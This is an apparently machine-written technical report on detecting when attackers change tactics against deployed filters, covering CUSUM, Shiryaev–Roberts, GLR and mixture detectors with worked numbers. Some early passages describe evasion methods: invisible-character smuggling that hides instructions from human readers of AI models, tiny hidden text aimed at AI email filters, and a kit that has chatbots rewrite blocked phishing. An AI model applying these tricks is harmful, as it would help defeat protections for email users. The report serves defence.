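# Detecting changes in attacks on a deployed model's inputs, and deciding when to retrain it

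## Why attacks on a deployed model change, and what its operator can do

Change detection for attacks on a deployed model means monitoring the inputs to a machine-learning model and raising an alarm when the people trying to fool it switch methods. It is needed wherever a model stands between attackers and something they want, as spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors do. A defence that fits last month's attacks can stop working without any visible fault, because the system records every successful attack as ordinary traffic.

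*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of such a model into two stages. In the training stage, a developer gives an algorithm labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", and the algorithm fits the model to them. In the deployment stage, the model predicts a label for each new, unlabelled input. The operator may learn the true label later, when a user reports a message or an analyst reads it, but for most inputs the operator never does. These late and incomplete labels are the operator's only direct evidence of the model's mistakes.

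Attackers can target either stage. Poisoning corrupts what the model learns from, usually by adding bad examples to the training data. Evasion leaves the trained model alone and alters the inputs so that the model gets them wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give real cases of both. In the poisoning case, around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails meant to mis-train its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. The evasion case comes from a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate manipulations. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any sophisticated optimisation.

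This report covers evasion attacks, but these are not fully separate from attacks on the training data. An operator who responds to evasion by retraining on new traffic lets attackers influence what the model learns. The Gmail attackers, for example, were counting on Google to keep updating its filter with newly received mail.

### Attackers adapt to the filter in front of them

Spam has the longest record of attacks changing in response to defenses. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers first misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat the text extraction, and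 defenders trained new filters on the images' visual features.

Attackers can also switch methods very quickly. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe a trick that Microsoft's security researchers found in phishing emails. Attackers break up words with invisible characters, so the reader sees "funding" while the email filter receives "fun" and "ding". Such characters were already known as a way to hide instructions to an AI model from human readers. According to The Indian Express's *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026), Microsoft's detections of the trick rose from roughly 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million on a single day in February 2026, reached 2.5 million within four more days, and fell sharply in mid-May. These figures count only messages in which Microsoft recognised the trick, so they show how quickly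 attackers took it up and dropped it, but not how many messages got past a filter.

### What sets adversarial drift apart

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a model receives, or in how that data relates to the right answer. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes adversarial drift, which attackers cause by adapting to the deployed model, and describes three characteristics of it.

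When attackers adapt to a deployed model, only the malicious inputs change. When spammers adapt to a filter, for example, everyone else goes on writing the same sort of email as before. Ordinary drift can affect any class. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) starts from the observation that malware and harmless software both evolve, and that a malware classifier goes out of date as they do. A change limited to malicious inputs is easy to overlook, because if one input in fifty is malicious, an average over all inputs may barely move even when the malicious ones change completely.

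How attacks change also depends on the deployed model, because attackers probe it before they try to get past it. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and modify the code until no scanner flags it. Criminals can now buy software that automates this process. TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* describes TheMailer, a phishing kit on sale since March 2026, which sends test messages, has an AI model rewrite any that land in the spam folder, and tries again.

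Sethi and Kantardzic draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence, that whoever designs the model has some control over which drifts are possible. For example, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a spam filter trained so that no word can count in a message's favour. Spammers then gain nothing by adding innocent words, and their next attack has to take some other, more laborious form.

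Finally, attackers aim their changes at the model's errors. Sethi and Kantardzic count a change as adversarial drift only if it makes the deployed model perform worse. Many changes do not, and a detector that reacts to every shift in the inputs will keep raising alarms over harmless ones, which wastes labelling effort and eventually makes users stop trusting the detector. Some changes in attacks are harmless in this sense too. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports on phishers who hid an Adidas newsletter, and in one case a whole romance novel, in type too small for a human to see, hoping that an AI filter would weigh the innocuous text and let the email through. The security company that spotted the tactic had not seen it work. With no known drop in any filter's performance, the tactic did not yet qualify as adversarial drift, though an operator would presumably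 still want to know about it.

Real changes often don't fit these marks neatly. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that malware changes for ordinary reasons, as its developers fix faults, add functions and produce versions for other environments. Such changes shift only the malicious class and may well make a scanner less accurate, even though nobody made them to evade it. So an operator who finds that only hostile inputs have shifted cannot conclude from this alone that attackers have adapted to the model.

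*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" differently, to mean poisoning, where an attacker feeds a continuously learning model false examples that imitate a genuine change. This report uses the term in Sethi and Kantardzic's sense.

### What one added word did to a spam filter

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) measured the damage in *Adversarial classification*, using a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded which of 54 chosen words each email contained, trained a naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the emails and tested it on the rest. A naive Bayes filter counts a word that is more common in spam as evidence of spam, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail as evidence against it. It combines this evidence as if the words were unrelated to one another.

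A spammer can exploit this by adding a word that has appeared mostly in legitimate mail. In the simulation, the attacker could add at most one word to each spam message and did not change legitimate mail. For each message, the attacker chose the option with the highest expected payoff. Adding a word reduced the payoff by a tenth of the value of a delivered message.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use this experiment as a motivating example and report averages over 100 random splits of the data:

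| | Clean emails | Spam with up to one added word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.886 | 0.761 |
| Share of spam that got through | 0.19 | 0.50 |

A test set of this size holds roughly 450 spam messages, so the number the filter missed rose from about 86 to about 225. Accuracy understates the harm because most of the emails in the collection are legitimate. The attacker did not change those, so the share of legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocked stayed the same. The 2020 table gives that share as 0.680, which must be an error, because a filter that blocked two thirds of legitimate mail could not reach an accuracy of 0.886 on this collection. A value of 0.068 fits the other figures, and Naveiro and colleagues report 0.066 for the same kind of filter in a closely related test.

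The size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for a 2026 filter. Naive Bayes on 54 words was a simple design even in 2018, and the simulated attacker knew how likely the filter was to flag each altered message, which is more than a real spammer would know. The share of spam that got through also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25. But the finding that an attack can take little effort still applies. One word per message was enough to make a filter that had caught four in five spam messages miss about half of them.

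### A running example and its vocabulary

The calculations from here on use made-up numbers for an invented filter that passes 20,000 inputs a day. Each day the operator draws 200 of these at random and has people label them. At first, 2% of the passed inputs are attacks the filter missed. Then the attackers change their methods and the share rises to 6%, which takes missed attacks from 400 a day to 1,200. The operator sees only the daily sample, where the expected number of missed attacks goes from 4 to 12.

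The attack pattern is the distribution of manipulations that attackers apply to inputs during a given period, meaning which ones they use and how often. The change point is the unknown moment when the distribution of the monitored data changes, which here is when the share of missed attacks rises from 2% to 6%. A false alarm is an alarm raised before any change has happened. Detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. With 200 labels and 800 extra missed attacks a day, each labelled input of delay means four more missed attacks.

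Reducing false alarms makes detection slower. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever a day's sample contains eight or more missed attacks. While nothing has changed, chance alone triggers an alarm on about one day in twenty. After the change, about one day in twelve still has fewer than eight and triggers no alarm. A higher threshold would make the false alarms rarer but lengthen the wait for a real one. A rule that accumulates evidence from one day to the next, such as CUSUM, improves this tradeoff but doesn't remove it.

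The single jump from 2% to 6% is a simplification. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a monitor that records only whether each task ended in a safety failure. The paper's attacker can change the probability of failure for each task, based on everything that has happened so far, so the failure rate may rise gradually, or rise and fall.

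### One hostile input, or a changed pattern

Detecting a hostile input is a different task from detecting a change in the pattern of hostile inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) addresses the first task. Its goal is to classify each query in a stream correctly, separating an attacker's queries from legitimate ones even when the attacker pads the sequence with harmless queries or spreads it over several accounts.

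Manipulated inputs are hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers bypassed ten published detection methods, and a later result that detecting such inputs is as hard as building a model that withstands them.

Detecting a change in attacks is less demanding than stopping each attack. Twelve missed attacks in a sample of 200, where four used to be normal, are evidence that something has changed, even if no available method could have stopped any of the twelve on arrival. Conversely, a filter may block thousands of copies of a familiar trick every day while the attack pattern stays the same. Change detection works only after the fact, so it can't protect anyone from the first attacks of a new kind, and it doesn't determine whether any single input is an attack.

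### Adjusting the model's inputs or training it again

Once an alarm turns out to be genuine, the operator can respond in two main ways. An inference-step adjustment changes how the existing model's inputs or outputs are handled, without retraining it. For instance, an operator could delete the invisible characters in phishing emails before the text reaches the filter. Robust retraining means training the model again, wholly or in part, on attacked examples so that it withstands them. For the phishing filter, the operator would add correctly labelled emails with broken-up words to the training data and retrain the filter.

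Retraining is the older response. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lowd and Meek, who described the added-word attack on spam filters in 2005, speculated that periodic retraining was the only effective answer to it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) bases both responses on a probability model of how an attacker turns an original input into the one that arrives. Its "reactive" defence keeps an ordinarily trained model and uses the attacker model to infer what the original input may have been, given the one that arrived. Its "proactive" defence builds the attacker model into training.

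Other work uses those two labels differently. Rios Insua and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had earlier listed frequent retraining as a reactive defence. Biggio and Roli call a defence proactive if the designer anticipates the attack before the system goes into service. Retraining after an alarm would therefore be reactive in their sense but proactive in the sense of Arce and colleagues. The terms "inference-step adjustment" and "robust retraining" avoid this ambiguity because they describe where the operator intervenes.

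## Detecting a known kind of change: CUSUM, false alarms and delay

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, accumulates evidence of a change from day to day, whereas a separate count of each day's missed attacks ignores what earlier days showed. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, call it arguably the most widely adopted method for detecting a change from one known distribution to another.

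### Building the statistic

Let f0 be the distribution of the monitored statistic before the change and f1 its distribution afterwards. In the running example, each observation is one label, which has a 2% chance of being a missed attack under f0 and a 6% chance under f1.

For an observation x, the likelihood ratio f1(x)/f0(x) is how many times as probable x is after the change as before it. A missed attack has a ratio of 0.06/0.02, or 3. Any other label has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. A missed attack adds 1.099 to the evidence for a change, and any other label subtracts 0.042.

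If the operator knew that a change could only have come at label k, the evidence for it would be the sum of these log-likelihood ratios from label k to the present. But the operator doesn't know k. CUSUM takes the sum for every possible k and keeps the largest, which, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out, amounts to plugging in the most likely change point. There is no need to store all these sums, because each new maximum follows from the previous one:

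W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)), with W_0 = 0

The detector raises an alarm the first time W_t reaches a threshold b.

The zero is there because "no change yet" is always one of the possibilities, and the evidence for a change that hasn't started is zero. It also shortens the delay in detecting a change. While nothing changes, the log-likelihood ratios average −0.0189 per label, so a sum without resets would fall to about −377 after 100 quiet days. Once the attackers changed methods, the sum would need another 70 days just to get back to zero.

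The resets also give a rough estimate of when the change began, since the most likely change point is the first label after W was last at zero. Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection*, use CUSUM to detect when a quantum computer has drifted out of calibration, and suggest re-running whatever it computed after the estimated change. A filter's operator could likewise re-check the inputs that the filter has passed since the estimated change. In the running example, if W is at zero when the attacks change, its last reset comes on average about 50 labels later, which makes the estimate about a quarter of a day late. If W is already above zero when the attacks change, the estimate can be too early.

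The same calculation can be written more simply for yes-or-no labels. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), each missed attack adds 1 to the sum, and every label, missed attack or not, subtracts a constant k. For a rise from 2% to 6%, k is 0.0365, so the sum climbs when missed attacks make up more than 3.65% of labels and falls otherwise. Hospitals can use the same chart to watch for a rise in failed treatments, as *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes.

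### Why the run length is at least e^b

The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of labels until a false alarm when nothing changes. A short argument gives a lower limit for the ARL. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses this argument for a close relative of CUSUM.

The relative is the Shiryaev–Roberts detector. For each possible change point it multiplies the likelihood ratios from that point to the present, and then it adds up all the products, where CUSUM keeps only the largest. The total R has its own simple update:

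R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f1(x_t)/f0(x_t), with R_0 = 0

While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1 (in the running example, 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1). R therefore grows by one per label on average, and when the detector stops, the expected value of R equals the expected number of labels so far. If the detector stops when R reaches e^b, R is at least e^b at that point, so the expected number of labels is also at least e^b.

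CUSUM can't raise its alarm any earlier than this, because when W is positive, e^W is the largest of the products that make up R and so can't exceed their total. CUSUM with threshold b therefore also has an ARL of at least e^b. Lorden's original proof, which *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) repeats, instead uses the fact that CUSUM in effect repeatedly starts a new sum that never resets. If a single such sum has a chance α of ever crossing the threshold while nothing changes, then CUSUM has an ARL of at least 1/α.

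### Why the delay is about b divided by the divergence

After the change the sum climbs. Its average gain per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f1 from f0, defined as the average of log f1(x)/f0(x) when x comes from f1:

D(f1‖f0) = Σ f1(x) log f1(x)/f0(x)

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In the running example, D is 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267 per label. A sum that starts at zero and gains D per label takes about b/D labels to reach b.

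The estimate b/D is approximate because the final label usually carries the sum somewhat past b, and the sum may reset a few more times before it starts to climb. In the running example, these two effects partly cancel, and b/D overstates the delay by about 6%.

Together, the two results imply that a detector with an ARL of γ has a delay of roughly log(γ)/D. The ARL grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so an operator can make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Xie and colleagues cite a result of Lai's that no detector with an ARL of γ can have a worst average delay shorter than log(γ)/D by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer.

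### The running example

Suppose the operator can tolerate one false alarm every 100 days. At 200 labels a day, that is an ARL of 20,000 labels. Then b = log 20,000 = 9.90, and the delay is about 9.90/0.0267, or 370 labels, which is 1.9 days. If reviewers take three days to label a sample, the total delay is about 4.9 days.

The operator can calculate the threshold b from the tolerable number of false alarms a month and the number of labels that arrive in a month, here about 6,000. If r false alarms a month are acceptable, the ARL has to be at least 6,000/r, and b = log(6,000/r). This assumes that the detector restarts from zero after each false alarm.

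| Tolerated false alarms | ARL (labels) | b | Delay (labels) | Delay (days) | Extra missed attacks before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 1,400 | 7.24 | 271 | 1.4 | 1,080 |
| One a month | 6,000 | 8.70 | 325 | 1.6 | 1,300 |
| One in 100 days | 20,000 | 9.90 | 370 | 1.9 | 1,480 |
| One a year | 73,000 | 11.20 | 419 | 2.1 | 1,670 |
| One in 1,000 days | 200,000 | 12.21 | 456 | 2.3 | 1,830 |

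Reducing false alarms from one every 100 days to one every 1,000 delays detection by about 86 labels, or less than half a day.

The size of the change matters far more. If the share of missed attacks rises only from 2% to 3%, and the operator has tuned the detector to that rise, a missed attack adds 0.405 and any other label subtracts 0.010. The divergence drops to 0.0022 per label, a twelfth of what it was. With the same threshold of 9.90 the delay becomes about 4,470 labels, or 22 days. The filter then lets through only 200 extra attacks a day, but over 22 days they add up to about 4,470, three times as many as get through before the alarm when the rate jumps to 6%. (This is one reason an attacker who knows about the detector may prefer small steps.)

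A detector tuned to 6% does even worse on the small rise. Its sum falls on average whenever missed attacks make up less than 3.65% of labels, so at 3% it can reach the threshold only through a chance cluster of missed attacks, which takes roughly 12,000 labels, or two months. The opposite mistake causes less delay. A detector tuned to 3% needs about 670 labels to detect a rise to 6%, instead of 370. So an operator who is unsure how big the change will be should probably tune to the smallest rise worth acting on.

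### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

In 1971, Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst-case average delay, which is the largest average delay over all possible change points and all possible observations before the change. Under this criterion, the best detector has the smallest worst-case average delay among all detectors with an ARL of at least γ.

Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ greater than 1, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011). The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that the operator knows f0 and f1, and that the distribution switches once, abruptly and permanently. The threshold must also produce an ARL of exactly γ. This is usually impossible with yes-or-no labels because the sum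 moves in fixed steps.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful history before the change. They prefer one of Pollak's criteria, which takes the worst change point but averages over the histories that could have led up to it. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that both criteria give the same delay for CUSUM, because the worst moment for a change is when W is at zero. Any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold. This worst case is common in the running example, where W is at zero after a little under half of all labels in quiet periods.

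The criteria disagree about which detector is best. Pollak's problem had no general exact solution in 2011, although variants of Shiryaev–Roberts come very close to optimal. Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for an operator who runs the same detector for a long time, restarts it after each false alarm, and wants the shortest average delay when the real change finally comes. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky recommend this formulation for detecting attacks on computer networks, and it seems to fit a deployed filter too. In practice the choice matters little, because when false alarms are rare, the delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts have the same leading term, log(γ)/D.

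### Calibrating the threshold

The ARL is at least e^b, but in the running example it is far higher. Allowing for overshoot at the threshold and for the time W spends at zero gives an ARL of about 1.6 million labels at b = 9.90, or one false alarm in 21 years, when the operator had asked for one in 100 days. A threshold of about 5.6 would give the intended ARL of 20,000 labels and cut the delay from 370 labels to about 190, just under a day. For the rise to 3%, the same correction shortens the delay from 22 days to about six.

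Whether CUSUM beats a simpler rule can depend on how its threshold is calibrated. The daily count, with its threshold of eight missed attacks, has an ARL of about 4,000 labels. If a change starts at the beginning of a day, the daily count detects it after about 220 labels on average. CUSUM takes about 310 labels with b = log 4,000, but about 130 with a threshold that actually gives an ARL of 4,000.

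The ARL is therefore worth computing properly. The easiest way is to simulate many long streams of labels at the normal 2% rate and record when the detector goes off in each. A faster method, which Brook and Evans published in 1972 and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) uses, is to divide the range from zero to b into small intervals, compute the chance that one observation moves the sum from each interval to each other one, and solve for the expected number of steps before the sum leaves the range. Yes-or-no data make it impossible to hit a target ARL exactly, so *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* uses the smallest achievable ARL above its target of 500.

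The ARL also doesn't show how often false alarms come early. For independent data, the waiting time until a false alarm is approximately exponential, so a detector with a true ARL of 20,000 labels has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a given month. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an ARL of about 117,000. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a bound that doesn't need the exponential approximation. For detectors of the Shiryaev–Roberts type with threshold A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. The bound also holds for CUSUM with A = e^b, because CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than the corresponding Shiryaev–Roberts detector. For a month of labels and A = 20,000, the bound is 30%.

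### Correlated data, daily cycles and many detectors

All of these figures assume independent labels, but attacks tend to come in campaigns, so one missed attack is often followed by similar ones. In the extreme case where every label appears twice in a row, the sum moves in double steps, and a threshold of 9.90 gives only as much protection as 4.95 does with independent labels. The true ARL falls from 1.6 million labels to about 21,000. The simple formula happens to set the threshold high enough to allow for this drop, but an operator who had calibrated the threshold to 5.6 by assuming independence would get a false alarm about every ten days.

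Drawing the daily sample at random from all of that day's traffic separates most near-copies, but it doesn't help with a campaign that raises the rate for a whole week. One remedy is to replace f0 and f1 with the probability of each observation given the ones before it. Xie and colleagues describe this version of CUSUM, which remains near-optimal under some conditions but requires a model of how observations depend on each other. Another remedy is to predict each observation from earlier ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites work from the 1990s that takes this approach. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky note that the ARL can be misleading for dependent data, because the waiting time may be far from exponential. They suggest instead limiting the chance of a false alarm within any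 window of a fixed length.

Regular cycles cause a related problem, because they can raise W when nothing has changed. Suppose the share of missed attacks is normally 1% on weekdays and 4.5% at weekends, which averages 2% over the week. The weekend rate is above the 3.65% at which the sum starts to climb, so W rises by about 3.9 on an ordinary weekend, more than a third of the way to a threshold of 9.90. *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (2019) and *A Bayesian Theory of Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (2019) model such data as independent observations whose distribution repeats with a fixed period. The detector then looks for departures from the cycle. The filter would need a separate f0 and f1 for each day of the week, or for each hour if the detector takes labels in order of arrival. Shuffling each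 day's sample also evens out a cycle within the day.

Many operators will want several detectors, such as one for each language or customer. If 50 detectors each receive 200 labels a day and each gives a false alarm every 100 days, the operator sees a false alarm about every two days. Adding log 50, or 3.9, to every threshold restores the original guarantee for the whole set, even if the streams are related, provided that each detector's own guarantee still holds given the data from all the others. The higher thresholds raise the delay from 370 labels to about 517.

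Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no detector with a finite ARL can guarantee that at most 5% of reported changes are false on average, regardless of when monitoring stops. If nothing ever changes, such a detector still eventually raises an alarm, and an operator who stops at the first report always stops at a false one. They propose instead limiting the ratio of the error, here the average fraction of reports that are false, to the expected length of monitoring. If that limit is α, an operator who expects to monitor for at most B steps has an error of at most αB.

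One of their procedures also requires less evidence from each stream when there is evidence of change in several at once. If five of the 50 change together, each needs log 5 less evidence than it would alone, or about 60 fewer labels in the running example. In their simulations with fixed change points, this procedure detected more of the true changes, and detected them sooner, than a version of CUSUM adjusted for monitoring time. It could suit an operator whose attackers try a new trick on several customers at once.

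### Adding a prior on the time of change

CUSUM makes no assumption about when attackers will change methods, but Shiryaev's formulation, from the early 1960s, assumes that the change has a fixed probability ρ of happening at each observation if it hasn't happened already. The probability that it happens at observation n is therefore ρ(1 − ρ)^(n−1). The detector then tracks p_t, the probability that the change has already happened, given everything observed so far.

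Each update has two steps. The first allows for the possibility that the change has only just happened, which gives q = p_t + (1 − p_t)ρ. The second applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, whose likelihood ratio is L:

p_{t+1} = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

When p_t is 50% and ρ is small, a missed attack raises the probability to 75%, and any other label lowers it to 49%. If the operator raises an alarm at 95%, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false. Shiryaev proved that, for independent data with known f0 and f1, this rule has the shortest average delay among all rules with the same chance of a false alarm. As with CUSUM, this result requires a threshold that meets the false-alarm target exactly.

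The prior doesn't necessarily make detection much faster. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's formula, the delay for a false-alarm chance of α is about log(1/α) divided by D + |log(1 − ρ)|, where D is the data's contribution per observation and |log(1 − ρ)| is the prior's. If the operator expects a change about every 100 days, ρ is 1/20,000, and the prior contributes 0.00005 per label while the data contribute 0.0267. The prior would matter as much as the data only if the operator expected a change about once every 37 labels.

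The formula holds when false alarms are very rare, and even a refined version can be quite inaccurate when they are common. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the refined version gave a delay of 10.3 observations at the loosest threshold, where the actual delay was 6.9, and 30.2 at the strictest, where it was 27.6.

Shiryaev's detector looks for a single change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, handle a series of changes by tracking the run length, which they define as the number of observations since the last change, not the time to a false alarm. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length. With each new observation, a run either grows by one or ends, and the chance that it ends is the hazard rate. For a run of τ observations, the hazard rate is the probability that a gap between changes is exactly τ, divided by the probability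 that it is at least τ. If the process is memoryless, the hazard rate is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the average gap. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a sensitivity setting, with smaller values making the detector quicker to infer a change.

The method also predicts each observation from earlier ones in the same run, so if the filter had missed many attacks in a run, the method would predict more misses. After a change, it starts from a prior over possible rates and estimates the new rate from the data, so the 6% doesn't have to be specified in advance. Adams and MacKay tried it on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, with λ set to 250 trading days, and compared the inferred runs with events such as the start of the oil embargo and Nixon's resignation. The method stores a probability for every possible run length, and the number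 of these grows with the data, so they suggest dropping those in the tail whose total probability is below about 1 in 10,000.

An alarm based on the probability that the current run length is exactly zero can't detect a change if the hazard rate is constant. That probability always equals 1/λ, whatever the data, because every run ends with the same probability. The operator should instead watch the total probability of short runs, such as those under 400 labels. The paper gives no ARL guarantee for any such rule, so the operator has to find the false-alarm rate by simulation.

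A Bayesian detector is the better choice when the operator has real information about when a change is likely. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026), a paper on forecasting models, suggests raising the prior probability of a change around known events such as product launches and demanding stronger evidence in quiet periods. For a filter, the publication of a new evasion trick might be such an event. A Bayesian detector also helps when the operator wants to weigh a response against its drawbacks, because that calculation can use a probability of change directly, unlike a CUSUM score. But attackers choose when to move, and they may well pick a quiet period, when a detector with this kind of prior is slowest to react. Unless the operator has good reason to trust the prior, CUSUM is safer, because its guarantees hold for every possible change point.

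## Detecting a change to an attack nobody has seen

A CUSUM detector accumulates evidence for one particular change, which attackers have no reason to make. The detector in the running example is tuned to a jump to 6%, and its statistic drifts downward when the rate is below about 3.65%, so it takes two months to detect a rise to 3%.

The same problem can arise with any monitored statistic. If the operator expected the distribution f1 and the attackers produce g instead, the average gain per observation is

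D(g‖f0) − D(g‖f1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum climbs only if the new data are closer to the expected attack than to normal traffic. For a rise to 3%, the first term is 0.0022 and the second is 0.0097, so the sum loses about 0.0075 per label.

### Covering a range of possible changes

One remedy is to estimate the new distribution from the data. For every possible change point, a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector finds the new rate that best fits the labels since then and computes the evidence for it. For yes-or-no labels, the evidence for a rise that began n labels ago is n × D(p̂‖2%), where p̂ is the observed share of missed attacks since then. Twelve missed attacks in the last 200 labels give 5.3, and twelve in the last 400 give only 0.9. Lorden analysed this detector in 1971. It does as well as a perfectly tuned CUSUM in the limit of very rare false alarms,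 according to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009).

But choosing the rate after seeing the labels breaks the simple guarantee on false alarms, which relied on the likelihood ratio averaging 1 while nothing has changed. Fitting the rate to a single label gives a missed attack a ratio of 1/0.02, or 50, and raises the average to 1.98. Three missed attacks in a row then give a summed log ratio of 11.7, past the threshold of 9.90. The operator has to find a safe threshold by simulation.

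GLR detectors also have to keep re-examining old data, so their memory use and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). Looking back over only a fixed window avoids this, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know. *RoS-Guard* (Zhu, Huang and Yang, 2026) describes a GLR detector for systems such as power grids, where attackers may inject false readings. The detector estimates the injected change separately at each time step, so it doesn't need to store old data and its update is as simple as CUSUM's. But the operator has to specify the smallest and largest change to look for.

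A mixture detector uses candidate rates chosen in advance. Suppose the operator runs five Shiryaev–Roberts detectors, tuned to 3%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and raises an alarm when the average of their totals reaches the threshold. Because each of the five has the original guarantee on false alarms, the average has it too. The average reaches the threshold by the time the best-tuned detector alone reaches five times the threshold, so not knowing the new rate adds at most log 5, or about 1.6, to the evidence needed. Shin and colleagues let the number of candidates grow slowly during monitoring.

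In robust CUSUM, the operator specifies a set of distributions that count as normal and a set that count as attacks, then tunes an ordinary CUSUM to the least favourable pair, which is roughly the normal distribution and the attack distribution closest to each other. Unnikrishnan and colleagues prove that this detector has the smallest possible worst-case delay over both sets if the pair satisfies a condition called joint stochastic boundedness. The condition is that the pair's log-likelihood ratio tends to be at least as high for every attack in the set as for the least favourable attack, and at least as low for every normal distribution in the set as for the least favourable normal one. For example, if normal rates are at most 2% and attack rates are at least 3%, the least favourable pair is 2% and 3%. This confirms the earlier advice to tune CUSUM to the smallest rise worth acting on.

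The least favourable pair can be hard to find for anything more complicated than a rate. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) shows that a suitable pair exists whenever the operator knows the distribution of normal inputs and the set of attack distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The resulting detector is optimal only in the limit as false alarms become rare.

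Approximate delays in labels, for a guaranteed ARL of 20,000, are:

| Detector | Rise to 3% | Rise to 6% | Rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 6% | 12,000 | 370 | 50 |
| Robust CUSUM, tuned to 3% | 4,470 | 670 | 140 |
| Mixture of five rates | 5,200 | 430 | 40 |

The mixture is never far from the best detector in any column, so it is the safest choice for an operator with no good guess about the next attack. Unnikrishnan and colleagues found in simulations that robust CUSUM beat the GLR detector for some parameter values when false alarms were moderately rare, but they didn't compare robust CUSUM with a mixture.

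### Dropping the model of normal data

The mixture and GLR detectors still need f0, the exact distribution of the monitored data in quiet periods. Shin and colleagues remove this requirement with what they call an e-detector. This is a running total M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ and every distribution that the operator counts as normal. In words, while nothing has changed, the expected total when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations. If an alarm goes off when M reaches A, the ARL is therefore at least A, by the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts.

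The running example's likelihood ratios meet this condition under a weaker assumption than independence. They average at most 1 as long as the chance of a missed attack, given all earlier labels, never exceeds 2%. That chance can vary below the limit, but attacks that come in campaigns still break the condition.

The method extends to any monitored number x between 0 and 1, such as an analyst's severity score. If the mean of x is at most m under normal conditions, the operator can multiply the evidence by 1 + λ(x − m) after each observation, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/m. The operator doesn't have to know anything else about how x varies.

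Shin and colleagues tried a detector of this kind on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's normal average was −1 or worse. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first season back with the team.

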